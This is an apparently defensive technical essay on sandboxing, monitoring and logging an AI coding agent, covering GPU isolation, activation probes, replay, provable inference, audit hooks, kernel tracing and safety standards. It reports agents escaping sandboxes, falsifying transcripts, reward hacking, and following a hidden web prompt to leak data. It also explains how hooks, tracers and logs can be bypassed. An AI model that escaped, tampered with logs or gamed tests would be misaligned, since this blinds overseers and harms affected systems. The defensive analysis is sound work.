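gVisor normally handles a program's system calls itself, but it can't replace NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for its GPU support, proposes forwarding the program's driver requests to the host. It explicitly rules out providing more isolation between GPU workloads than the driver and hardware already do. gVisor still restricts everything else the training script does, such as opening files and network connections.

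Confining GPU workloads is useful because a downloaded model can be dangerous before it reaches the GPU. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, noted that most models available online used Pickle, a format that can execute Python code when a program loads it. gVisor helps protect the host from such code. Perot expected little slowdown, since GPU programs make few system calls and gVisor adds no overhead to shared memory. But gVisor supports only certain GPUs and driver versions. In April 2025, the documentation for *nvproxy*, the component that forwards GPU requests, listed the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100 as supported.

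Another option is to give a virtual machine the whole GPU. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes how its agent sandboxes do this with VFIO, a Linux feature that assigns a device directly to a guest. The guest runs NVIDIA's driver, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver gains control of the guest, not the host. The host's security still depends on VFIO and on the hardware that stops the GPU from accessing memory outside the guest. Docker calls GPU passthrough experimental and supports it only on Linux computers with x86-64 processors. Nothing else can use the GPU at the same time, so this doesn't work on a laptop that needs its only GPU for the display.

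NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU, but the host then has to run NVIDIA's management software again. Licensing is also an obstacle. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* advises against using vGPU with one Linux distribution because the distribution's makers can't obtain and test the guest driver, which NVIDIA doesn't distribute publicly.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs, including the A100 and H100, into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. This keeps one user's job from reading another's data or taking its computing power. It doesn't protect the host from attacks through the driver, because containers using different parts of the GPU still send requests to the same driver.

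Confidential computing mainly protects a workload from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and the system encrypts data on its way to a supported GPU such as the H100. The hardware can also sign a report of the firmware and software it started, which a customer can check before sending data. A company could use this to hide its source code from a cloud provider. But confidential computing doesn't restrict what an agent inside the virtual machine does, and it prevents the host from inspecting the agent's memory.

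| Method | Code and hardware that must be correct to protect the host | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Container with GPU access | Host kernel, NVIDIA's driver and container tools, GPU | Least separation |
| gVisor | gVisor, the host functions it uses, NVIDIA's driver, GPU | Certain GPUs and driver versions |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine | Hypervisor, VFIO, memory-protection hardware, GPU | Nothing else can use the GPU |
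| vGPU | Hypervisor, NVIDIA's host software, GPU | Licensing, certain GPUs |
| MIG with containers | Same as for a container | Separates GPU jobs from each other but not from the host |

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container tool

Developers usually connect containers to a GPU with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which adds the necessary devices and libraries when a container starts. Like other container software, it runs on the host with high privileges.

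In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a race condition in the toolkit. Like the flaw in isolated-vm, it involves a gap between checking something and using it. NVIDIA's record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), rates the toolkit flaw 8.5 out of 10 and says a successful attack might let the attacker run code and gain higher privileges. The flaw affects all versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says version 1.19.1 fixes it.

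The toolkit has had similar problems before. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes another race condition, which could give a malicious container image access to the host's files under the default configuration. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records a third flaw, in the code that prepares a container to start. Developers should therefore update the toolkit promptly and not let the agent choose which images it starts with GPU access. These precautions are still needed with gVisor, because Perot's setup uses the same toolkit. Giving a virtual machine the whole GPU keeps the toolkit off the host.

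For the repair agent, the safest approach is to keep the GPU out of its main environment. The scaffolding could offer a tool that sends a training script and its data to a disposable GPU machine with no passwords and no network access, then collects the trained model. An attacker who exploited the driver would control a machine that held little beyond the script, the data and the model. The scaffolding should save the model in a format that can't run code, or loading it could spread the attack to the main environment.

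### What an activation probe measures

As a language model processes text, each layer calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Most monitoring tools read the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download, has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. A developer collects activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and finds a set of weights that separates the two groups. A simple probe then calculates

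*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* contains one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor can raise an alarm or stop the model.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) demonstrates the whole process with toxic comments and GPT-2, a small older model. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, the probes gave the toxic one a higher score 82% to 85% of the time. When one of the probes then monitored new prompts, it scored an insult at 0.991 and stopped the model after a single token, while a polite message scored 0.025 and went through. Khatri presents this as a test of the software, not as a usable toxicity detector.

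*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for agents that reads the model's activations just before the agent acts and estimates whether its next action will follow a prompt injection from a tool's result. If the score were high, the repair agent's scaffolding could refuse the tool call.

Another target is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for instance by working towards a hidden test instead of fixing the bug. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50% to 96% of runs of three open-weight models, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers built probes for it by comparing average activations between groups of simple, artificial coding examples. The probes detected cases that a second model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability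 tools, so it has an interest in this result.

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, in which one model converts an activation into a text description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's activations appeared to represent the situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The method also needs far more computing resources than a probe, because both of its models start as full copies of the model being examined.

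### Why fast inference engines are hard to monitor

Companies run models on inference engines, programs designed to serve many users at once, such as the popular open-source vLLM. In ordinary PyTorch, researchers can copy the activations from any layer of a model by attaching a function called a hook, but vLLM's optimisations interfere with this in several ways.

**Batching.** vLLM processes many requests together and changes the group at each step. It puts their activations in one table with a row for each token. Suppose request A contributes three tokens, and requests B and C contribute one each. Rows 1 to 3 belong to A, row 4 to B and row 5 to C. If B finishes and A contributes only one token in the next step, row 2 now belongs to C instead of A. A monitor that doesn't update its list of rows at every step could stop the wrong user's request.

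**Compiled graphs.** Generating one token takes many short GPU operations, and starting each one separately wastes time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. A Python hook runs during the recording but not the replays, so a monitor that relies on the hook receives no data from the replays. Developers can turn the graphs off, but *Foundry* (2026) reports that this noticeably slows text generation.

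**Fused operations.** Engines combine several GPU operations into one to avoid storing the intermediate results, so a hook can't copy those results. For example, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, couldn't read attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, without modifying the fused attention code. Fusion can also mislead a monitor. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer returns two values whose sum is the residual stream. A simple hook would take only the first and feed the probe the wrong numbers without any error message.

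A large model may not fit on one GPU, so the engine splits each layer across several GPUs or assigns different layers to different GPUs. The monitor then has to find the GPU that holds the internal states it reads, and sometimes combine partial results from several.

### What the tools provide, and the slowdown

Ko and colleagues say vLLM itself doesn't let developers read or change a model's important internal states. vLLM can export some of them, but according to the documentation for their plug-in, *vLLM Hook*, this requires loading an extra model meant for speeding up generation. Developers have built several add-ons instead.

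| Tool | Compiled graphs | Several GPUs | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Must be off in vLLM | Not validated | Too small to measure with GPT-2 on a laptop processor; no GPU figures |
| DMI-Lib | Can stay on | Not stated | 0.4–6.8% for batch jobs, about 6% for live requests |
| vLLM Hook v1 | On by default | Not stated | "Small", with no figure |
| vLLM-Lens | Not stated | Yes, including across servers | No comparable figure |

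Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib makes the copying step part of the compiled graph. It first copies activations to a separate area of GPU memory, then moves them to the host in the background. Other tools with similar features added 2 to 15 times as much delay. *vLLM-Lens* has run on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model spread over four servers, but it reads only the residual stream.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured the probe's own calculation at under 0.7 milliseconds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, including the time to read the activations. That delay is negligible if the probe runs once per prompt. If a monitor did the same for every token, and generating a token takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, the slowdown could be about 1% to 14%.

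Moving the data can be the bigger problem. The probe in that paper uses 663,552 numbers per token from Llama 3.3 70B, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. A server generating 10,000 tokens a second would have to move about 13 gigabytes a second to send all these numbers to the host. A probe that reads one layer needs only about 16 kilobytes per token, so developers should find out which layer works best before deployment.

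When a monitor can't keep up with a model, the operator has to either slow the model down or let the monitor miss data. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that ran in the background. By default, the software discarded data when the queue was full, and the probe missed about half of the activations. When the software waited for space in the queue instead, the probe received every activation, but the model generated text at less than half its normal speed. A safety monitor that silently skips half its input fails Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

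A monitor that can block requests also needs a rule for when the probe crashes or takes too long. Khatri recommends stopping the request when unchecked output would be worse than an incomplete answer. In vLLM, the model may produce a few more tokens before it stops. These extra tokens needn't matter for an agent, because the scaffolding can wait for the probe's result before carrying out a tool call. However, a probe that pauses generation in vLLM delays every request in the batch.

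### How far to rely on a probe

Monitoring a model's text may become less effective as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes.

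According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Probes can learn a shortcut, such as a word that happened to appear in most of the dangerous training examples, and can become less accurate when the model or the type of task changes. Khatri adds that nobody knows how well they resist deliberate attacks. Because a probe's accuracy isn't guaranteed, it can't replace limits on the agent's access to files and the network.

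### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Most models choose each token partly at random, but a developer can turn this off or use the same random numbers each time. The answer may still vary because of rounding. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds from left to right, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds in pairs, the first pair gives 100 and the second gives 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they still occur.

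The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processing units. If there is one row of numbers to add, the GPU splits it between the units and combines the results, as in (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, it gives each unit whole rows and adds each row from left to right. Another user's request can therefore change the last digits of a result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

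Willison (2025) quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that a model's output varies between identical runs mainly because the load on the server changes, and with it the batch size. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel work within the GPU. This variation also occurs on ordinary processors. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which scores differed by up to 70% between the best and worst runs, despite settings that should have made the output repeatable.

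Thinking Machines published GPU code that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. But the GPU then can't use the fastest method for each batch, and Zhao and colleagues found that such code can reduce a server's token output by up to 74%. Their own system, CoRun, keeps the faster code and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches padded with dummy entries. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed-order code and 32.6 with CoRun.

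CoRun guarantees the same output only if the model, hardware, software versions, number format and division of work across GPUs stay the same. Yu and colleagues found that monitoring can also change the output. Most of their collection points had no effect on it, but a few changed it slightly by preventing the engine from fusing operations. An operator who wants identical output should use the same collection points in every run.

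### Replaying an incident

Suppose the repair agent deletes a database, and an investigator resends the same prompt to find out why. The model may do something harmless this time, even if nobody has changed it. Exact replay requires all the conditions that CoRun sets, plus the original random numbers and every tool result. Few operators are likely to accept a large slowdown on all their traffic to make replay possible, but an operator could use repeatable settings only for agents with dangerous permissions.

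Even without an exact replay, investigators can run the same situation many times and count how often the model makes the same mistake. They can also feed the recorded text back into the model and read its activations at each step. The tokens are already fixed, so small rounding differences can't change the text. Both methods require the original model and an accurate record.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the incident, spending six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that it couldn't query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that agents had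 successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Henry notes that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and concludes that the model's internal states could have been read but weren't. That is a fair point, although existing tools might not have explained such long and complicated runs. An operator who wants to be able to read those states later should preserve the exact model version and have the inference engine itself record the tokens in storage that the agent can't alter.

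### Checking which model answered

A company that tests a model also needs to know that the provider is still running it. A provider or an intermediary could substitute a cheaper model, and an attacker could alter the replies before they reach the company. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says users can't reliably detect this from the output alone.

A customer can check which model a provider is running by rerunning the prompt on a trusted copy and comparing the answers. Rounding may make an honest provider's answer differ, so the customer has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest provider might use a slightly altered model whose answers stay within that tolerance. Repeatable inference would allow a stricter comparison, but only on matching hardware and software. A customer who trusts the hardware's maker can also check what a server is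 running through the signed reports that confidential computing provides.

Cryptographic proofs require neither a second run nor trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to a reply, which anyone can use to check that the committed model produced that reply. Anthropic and its partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

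Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

- Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- The prover needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

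Proving every reply would therefore be far too expensive for most services. Proving a random 1% of replies would add roughly 72% to 94% to a provider's GPU costs, which might be acceptable for a few critical uses. The provider would have to send each reply before learning whether it must prove it. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for the replies it had to prove.

The developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is safe, or that the scaffolding carried out only what the reply requested.

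### Who can use these controls

Attaching a probe requires access to the model's parameters and control of the engine that runs the model. A developer who calls Claude or GPT through an API receives only text and can't read activations, fix the batch size or preserve an old version of the model. The provider can do all of this, but customers usually can't adjust its monitors or check how well they work. Outside investigators depend on the provider's cooperation too, as METR did.

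The repair agent's owner could instead run an open-weight model and attach probes to it. That requires expensive hardware and staff who understand the inference engine, and the model may be less capable. A cheaper option is to keep using the API but first run each bug report through a small open-weight model with a probe for prompt injections. This could catch some attacks before they reach the main model. But the probe would measure only the small model's response, so it might miss an attack that affects only the main model.

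## Recording what an agent does

To explain an incident, investigators need an accurate record of what the agent did. Choosing where to record involves the same trade-off as choosing where to enforce controls. Records made near the model include the reasons for an action, but other programs can bypass the recording software. Records made near the kernel cover every program but contain little context.

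*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that added auditing to Python, describes two monitoring problems, "limited context" and "auditing bypass". With limited context, an operating-system monitor may report that a program has opened a port without being able to show what led to it. With auditing bypass, a company that watches for the download program `curl` can miss a script that fetches the same file with Python's own download function. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

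### Framework traces

Most agent frameworks let developers register callbacks, functions the framework runs before or after each model request and tool call. Many callbacks write traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and performance data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for operations such as running an agent or executing a tool. The conventions are still in development. Recording the messages and system instructions is optional, so a trace may show that a tool ran without showing what the model had read beforehand.

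Cowork has similar defaults. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork can report prompts, tool calls, file access and approvals, and an identifier links each event to the prompt that triggered it. But it exports nothing until an administrator enters an address to send the events to, and current versions then send only metadata unless the company opts in to more. Shell commands, for instance, appear only if the company turns on tool details, so a company that does this only after an incident will have no commands from the incident to examine.

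A framework trace doesn't cover what a shell command does after it starts. The log may also be easy to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple JSON file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the agent's runtime write to the log and using storage that accepts additions but not changes.

### Python's audit hooks

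Since version 3.8, CPython has reported sensitive operations as audit events. These include importing a module, opening a file, starting a program and connecting to a server. Each event has a name and a fixed list of arguments. A developer can add a hook, a function that Python calls whenever an event occurs. For example, `sys.addaudithook(print)` prints every event. A hook can log the event, raise an error to abort the operation, or end the process. Python has no function for removing a hook. Without hooks, auditing has a negligible effect on speed, which changed by no more than about 5% in either direction in most of Dower's benchmarks.

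PEP 578 also added a hook for files that Python is about to run as code. A company can use it to reject any file that isn't on an approved list. The hook doesn't apply to code that a program builds as text and then executes, so the company also needs an audit hook that checks the `compile` event.

Dower rules out treating audit hooks as a sandbox because ordinary programs need many of the operations an attacker would use, which is much the same reason pysandbox failed. For example, blocking the compilation of text into code would also stop Python from importing modules from source. Dower also argues that blocking an attacker early tends to push them towards methods that are harder to detect.

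Hooks also cover only the operations for which Python's developers have written events. Stinner, who had built pysandbox, called this a game of "whack a mole" in 2021, because an attacker can exploit any operation the developers forgot. Python's *Audit events table* shows that, six years after the first events appeared, version 3.14 added one for an internal function that starts child processes.

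How much a hook can be trusted depends on whether a developer adds it from Python or from C. According to the documentation for Python's *sys* module, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" a hook added from Python. Such a hook also covers only the current interpreter, and existing hooks can reject it without an error, so a developer can't assume it is active. Dower added the documentation's warning about sandboxes in 2022.

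An audit hook added from C covers every interpreter in the process. If a developer adds it before Python starts, no Python code can run without it. *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) describes hooks in C as faster and hard to bypass, but they require a custom version of Python. Python's documentation treats adding hooks from C as the minimum for security, and advises removing or closely monitoring modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as `ctypes`.

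The repair agent can't easily follow that last piece of advice, because PyTorch uses `ctypes` and contains a lot of compiled code. Even a hook written in C shares its process's memory with the code it records. The agent might also install a second copy of Python without the hook. Audit hooks can therefore add useful detail to other records, but they can't guarantee a complete record.

Audit events can still help reveal tampering. Importing a module normally produces several events in a row, so if the `import` event appears without the usual `compile` event, someone may have interfered with the auditing (Dower, 2017). This example comes from *PEP 551*, a guide for administrators that Dower later withdrew. The guide also recommends logging an event before aborting the operation, so that administrators can find out why a process stopped.

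### Tracing in the kernel

On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that each one is safe before running it. A tracer built this way can record when any process starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection, whatever language the process is written in.

AgentSight also uses eBPF to recover some of the missing context. It copies the agent's messages to and from the model inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption, so the agent's code doesn't need to change. It then links each of the model's replies to later system calls by checking whether the process that made the call descends from the agent, whether the call came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether the reply mentions the same file or command.

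Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that was building a C project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model identified the attack from those. In three other tasks, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9%.

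AgentSight follows only the agent's descendant processes, so it misses some delayed effects. If an agent adds a job to the system's schedule, the scheduler may run that job hours later in an unrelated process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange with the model. The label passes from the agent's process to any file it writes, then to any process that opens or runs the file, and on to that process's connections. If the repair agent changes a build file and the developer runs the build the next day, the agent's owner could use the label to connect the two.

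AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It traced both of the delayed attacks that the researchers staged. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would miss these attacks, but left a direct comparison for future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread too far or get lost. The labels are in kernel memory, so restarting the machine would presumably erase them.

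Code running under an ordinary account can't remove an eBPF tracer, but code with administrator rights on the same kernel can. A tracer can also lose data even when no one attacks it. AgentLoupe, for example, captures only about the first 128 KiB of each encrypted record and marks longer ones as incomplete.

macOS and Windows have their own equivalents. Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports program starts and file operations to security software that Apple has authorised, and that software can refuse some of them. Monitoring internet connections requires a separate framework. Event Tracing for Windows can record processes, files and connections but can't block them, so security products that need to block actions also install drivers.

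### Network proxies

A proxy that filters traffic can also log the destination, time and size of each transfer. It doesn't record activity that stays on the machine, and it usually can't identify which program sent a request.

The log is hardest to alter when the proxy runs outside the agent's environment. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes this setup for cloud Cowork sessions, where code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass the proxy. But even an unaltered log, if it listed only destinations, would have shown the Cowork leak as ordinary traffic to Anthropic.

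### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that gains enough authority in its environment could change or delete any log kept there. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so this is a practical concern. The simplest remedy is to send each entry immediately to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them.

Anthropic offers companies a record of agent activity that is stored on a server, so the agent can't edit it from the user's computer. According to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the record includes transcripts of prompts, responses and tool activity. The service is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes some versions of Claude Code, such as the one on the web.

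Cryptography can make changes to a log detectable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends hash-chained records, which work like this. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record. If someone changes record 5, fingerprint 5 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole file could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the logging software should regularly copy the latest one to a place the attacker can't reach. If it does this every ten minutes, an attacker can secretly rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records.

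*NovaFabric* (2026) argues that audits need this kind of protection and that ordinary traces don't provide it. But a hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the records since the last copy, not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them.

A detailed log is also a target for attackers, because it may contain source code, personal data and passwords. The company should limit who can read it and how long it keeps the most sensitive entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for protecting its logs, and asks developers to build software that records enough information.

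### One test in four logs

Suppose the repair agent runs `pytest tests/test_sync.py`. The test is a Python script that starts `curl`, which uploads `report.txt` to `files.example.net`. All traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the agent's environment.

| Recording point | Entry | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Framework trace, with tool details on | Shell tool ran `pytest tests/test_sync.py`; approved automatically; succeeded after 4 seconds; prompt identifier | `curl`, the file and the connection |
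| Python audit hook | `subprocess.Popen`, with `curl` and its arguments | The connection, because `curl` isn't a Python program; the user's request |
| Kernel tracer | `python` started `curl`; `curl` opened `report.txt` and connected to the proxy | The site that the proxy contacted, unless the tracer saves `curl`'s arguments; the user's request |
| Network proxy | Connection to `files.example.net`, allowed, 48 KB sent | The program that sent the data; the contents, unless the proxy decrypts them |

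If the test script used Python's own networking functions instead of `curl`, the audit hook would also record `socket.connect`. If a compiled library made the connection directly, the hook would not record it, but the kernel tracer and proxy still would. If tool details were turned off, the framework trace would show only that a shell command had succeeded.

An investigator has to combine these entries. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how a security team uses the time and machine to match the agent's reports with the computer's records. Matching them is harder when an agent runs several commands at once. A shared identifier, like AgentLoupe's labels, is more reliable than a similar timestamp.

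### Records that can also stop an action

Some recording points can block an action as well as log it. A framework callback that runs before the tool call could block the whole test. The audit hook could stop Python from starting `curl`, and the proxy could reject the connection. AgentSight and AgentLoupe only report what happened, but another type of eBPF program, which attaches to Linux's security checks, can block an operation. Traces the framework exports after a tool finishes can only help explain the result. Activation probes can act earlier than any of these, before the model's output becomes a tool call.

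A proxy or hook can block an action when it can't write the log entry, whereas a tracer that only observes may lose events when its buffer fills. An owner who requires a complete record should therefore have at least one recording point that stops the agent if logging fails.

Some attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards. If hidden instructions in a tool's result lead an agent to leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore scans tool results before they reach the model, even though this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

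### What isolation hides

Endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious programs and files on employees' computers, couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. It detected only what Anthropic calls "an opaque hypervisor process". Administrators could collect event logs afterwards, but these couldn't replace live monitoring, because a log that arrives after a leak can help a company investigate it but not stop it.

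Cowork can now send its events in real time, which removes much of the delay. But the events come from Cowork's own software, so they have the limits of any framework trace. Endpoint software still can't inspect the virtual machine, and it can't observe cloud sessions because they run on Anthropic's servers.

Other strong forms of isolation have the same problem. A tracer on the host can record the system calls of programs in an ordinary container, but with gVisor or a virtual machine it records little more than the sandbox's own activity. Developers who choose stronger isolation therefore have to add monitoring inside the sandbox.

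Security software running outside the virtual machine can at least monitor the machine's files. Elastic's rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* raises an alert if something unexpectedly changes the files from which Cowork's virtual machine starts. An attacker who altered them could run code in later sessions, where the company's software wouldn't detect it.

For the repair agent, the owner could run a kernel tracer inside the virtual machine and give the agent an account without administrator rights. The tracer should send its events out immediately, since an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel could switch the tracer off. The proxy's log on the host would survive this. The owner should also test the connection to the log server. Niemi warned that if Cowork's sandbox blocked the server's address, exports would "fail silently". Anthropic says Cowork now permits the address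 automatically, but other software may not. Sending a test event regularly would help the owner tell an idle agent from a broken log.

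## Whether safety-critical agent software needs stricter engineering standards

Sandboxes, proxies and loggers limit an agent, and developers often build them as quickly as they build the agent itself. In factories and aircraft manufacturing, engineers class comparable software as safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure someone or cause serious damage, and they follow much stricter rules for it.

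By that definition, the repair agent isn't safety-critical when it fixes a photo-sharing website, but it might be if the repository contains the code for an insulin pump. Many agents fall between these cases, because a failure could leak private data or damage other companies' computers without physically hurting anyone.

### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It covers a system's whole life, which an outline by ABB, an engineering company, divides into 16 phases from concept to decommissioning. The third phase, hazard analysis, comes before anyone designs the system. Engineers list the events that could cause harm and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They then work out how much each safety function has to reduce the risk,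 which sets the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

DO-178C applies to software in civil aircraft. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more evidence, and more of that evidence has to come from someone other than the programmer.

Suppose the repair agent may write to a path only if the path is inside the repository and outside the `.git` folder. At level A, engineers would record this rule as a requirement and link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. All code would also have to trace back to a requirement, so nobody could add a debugging exception that no requirement explains. The tests would have to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Three tests are enough for this rule: a path that meets both conditions, one outside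 the repository and one inside `.git`. If the team later let the agent make commits, it would have to identify every affected requirement and test and repeat the checks.

All three tests could pass even if the code ignored links that lead out of the repository. The team would catch this only if someone had written a requirement about links. The purpose of hazard analysis is to find such missing requirements. In one common method, HAZOP, engineers apply a list of guide words to each step of a process. The list from Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, includes "no", "more", "as well as", "other than", "late" and "before". For each word, the engineers ask what would happen if the step went wrong in that way.

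### Why a miss rate is a poor safety rating

IEC 61508 gives two sets of limits, depending on how often a system needs the safety function.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
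| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The checker in Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, so it does not meet even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which requires a failure rate below 10%. If the checker's true miss rate were 9%, the low end of the uncertainty range, it would barely qualify. Asking a person to review the actions instead would be worse, since Anthropic's paid testers missed far more dangerous commands than the checker did.

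The comparison with SIL 1 is generous, because an agent may attempt far more than one overeager action a year. If it attempts one every 100 hours and the checker misses 17%, about 0.0017 get through per hour, which is 170 times the SIL 1 limit. To stay within the limit, the agent could attempt only one in about 17,000 hours, or nearly two years of continuous work. According to Schneider Electric, engineers also have to add up the failure rates of every component in the chain, which here would include the scaffolding that carries out a refusal.

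A better score wouldn't be enough to earn a SIL. ABB calls demonstrating one "far more than a quantitative exercise", because the system's structure and the way engineers developed it also count. The failure rates mainly describe hardware, such as a relay that sticks at random. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails every time the conditions that trigger a fault recur, so the standard sets out software development methods for each level instead of a failure rate.

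Attackers make the figures even less useful. An attacker looks for the inputs that a checker misses, whereas the pressure in a tank doesn't rise in whatever way the sensor is worst at detecting. On prompt injection benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 would fall in the SIL 2 band for a single attempt (0.1%) but only in SIL 1 after a hundred adaptive attempts (5–6%).

Official texts on AI are of little help in setting such limits for agents. Anthropic refers readers to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute, to guidance on adopting agents from six government agencies, and to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and doesn't set a failure rate for any component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more relevant. It discusses AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI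 system's mistakes, but it has no binding requirements. The EU's AI Act has binding rules on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in certain products and in critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs ordinary software would normally fall outside that category.

### The case for full safety standards

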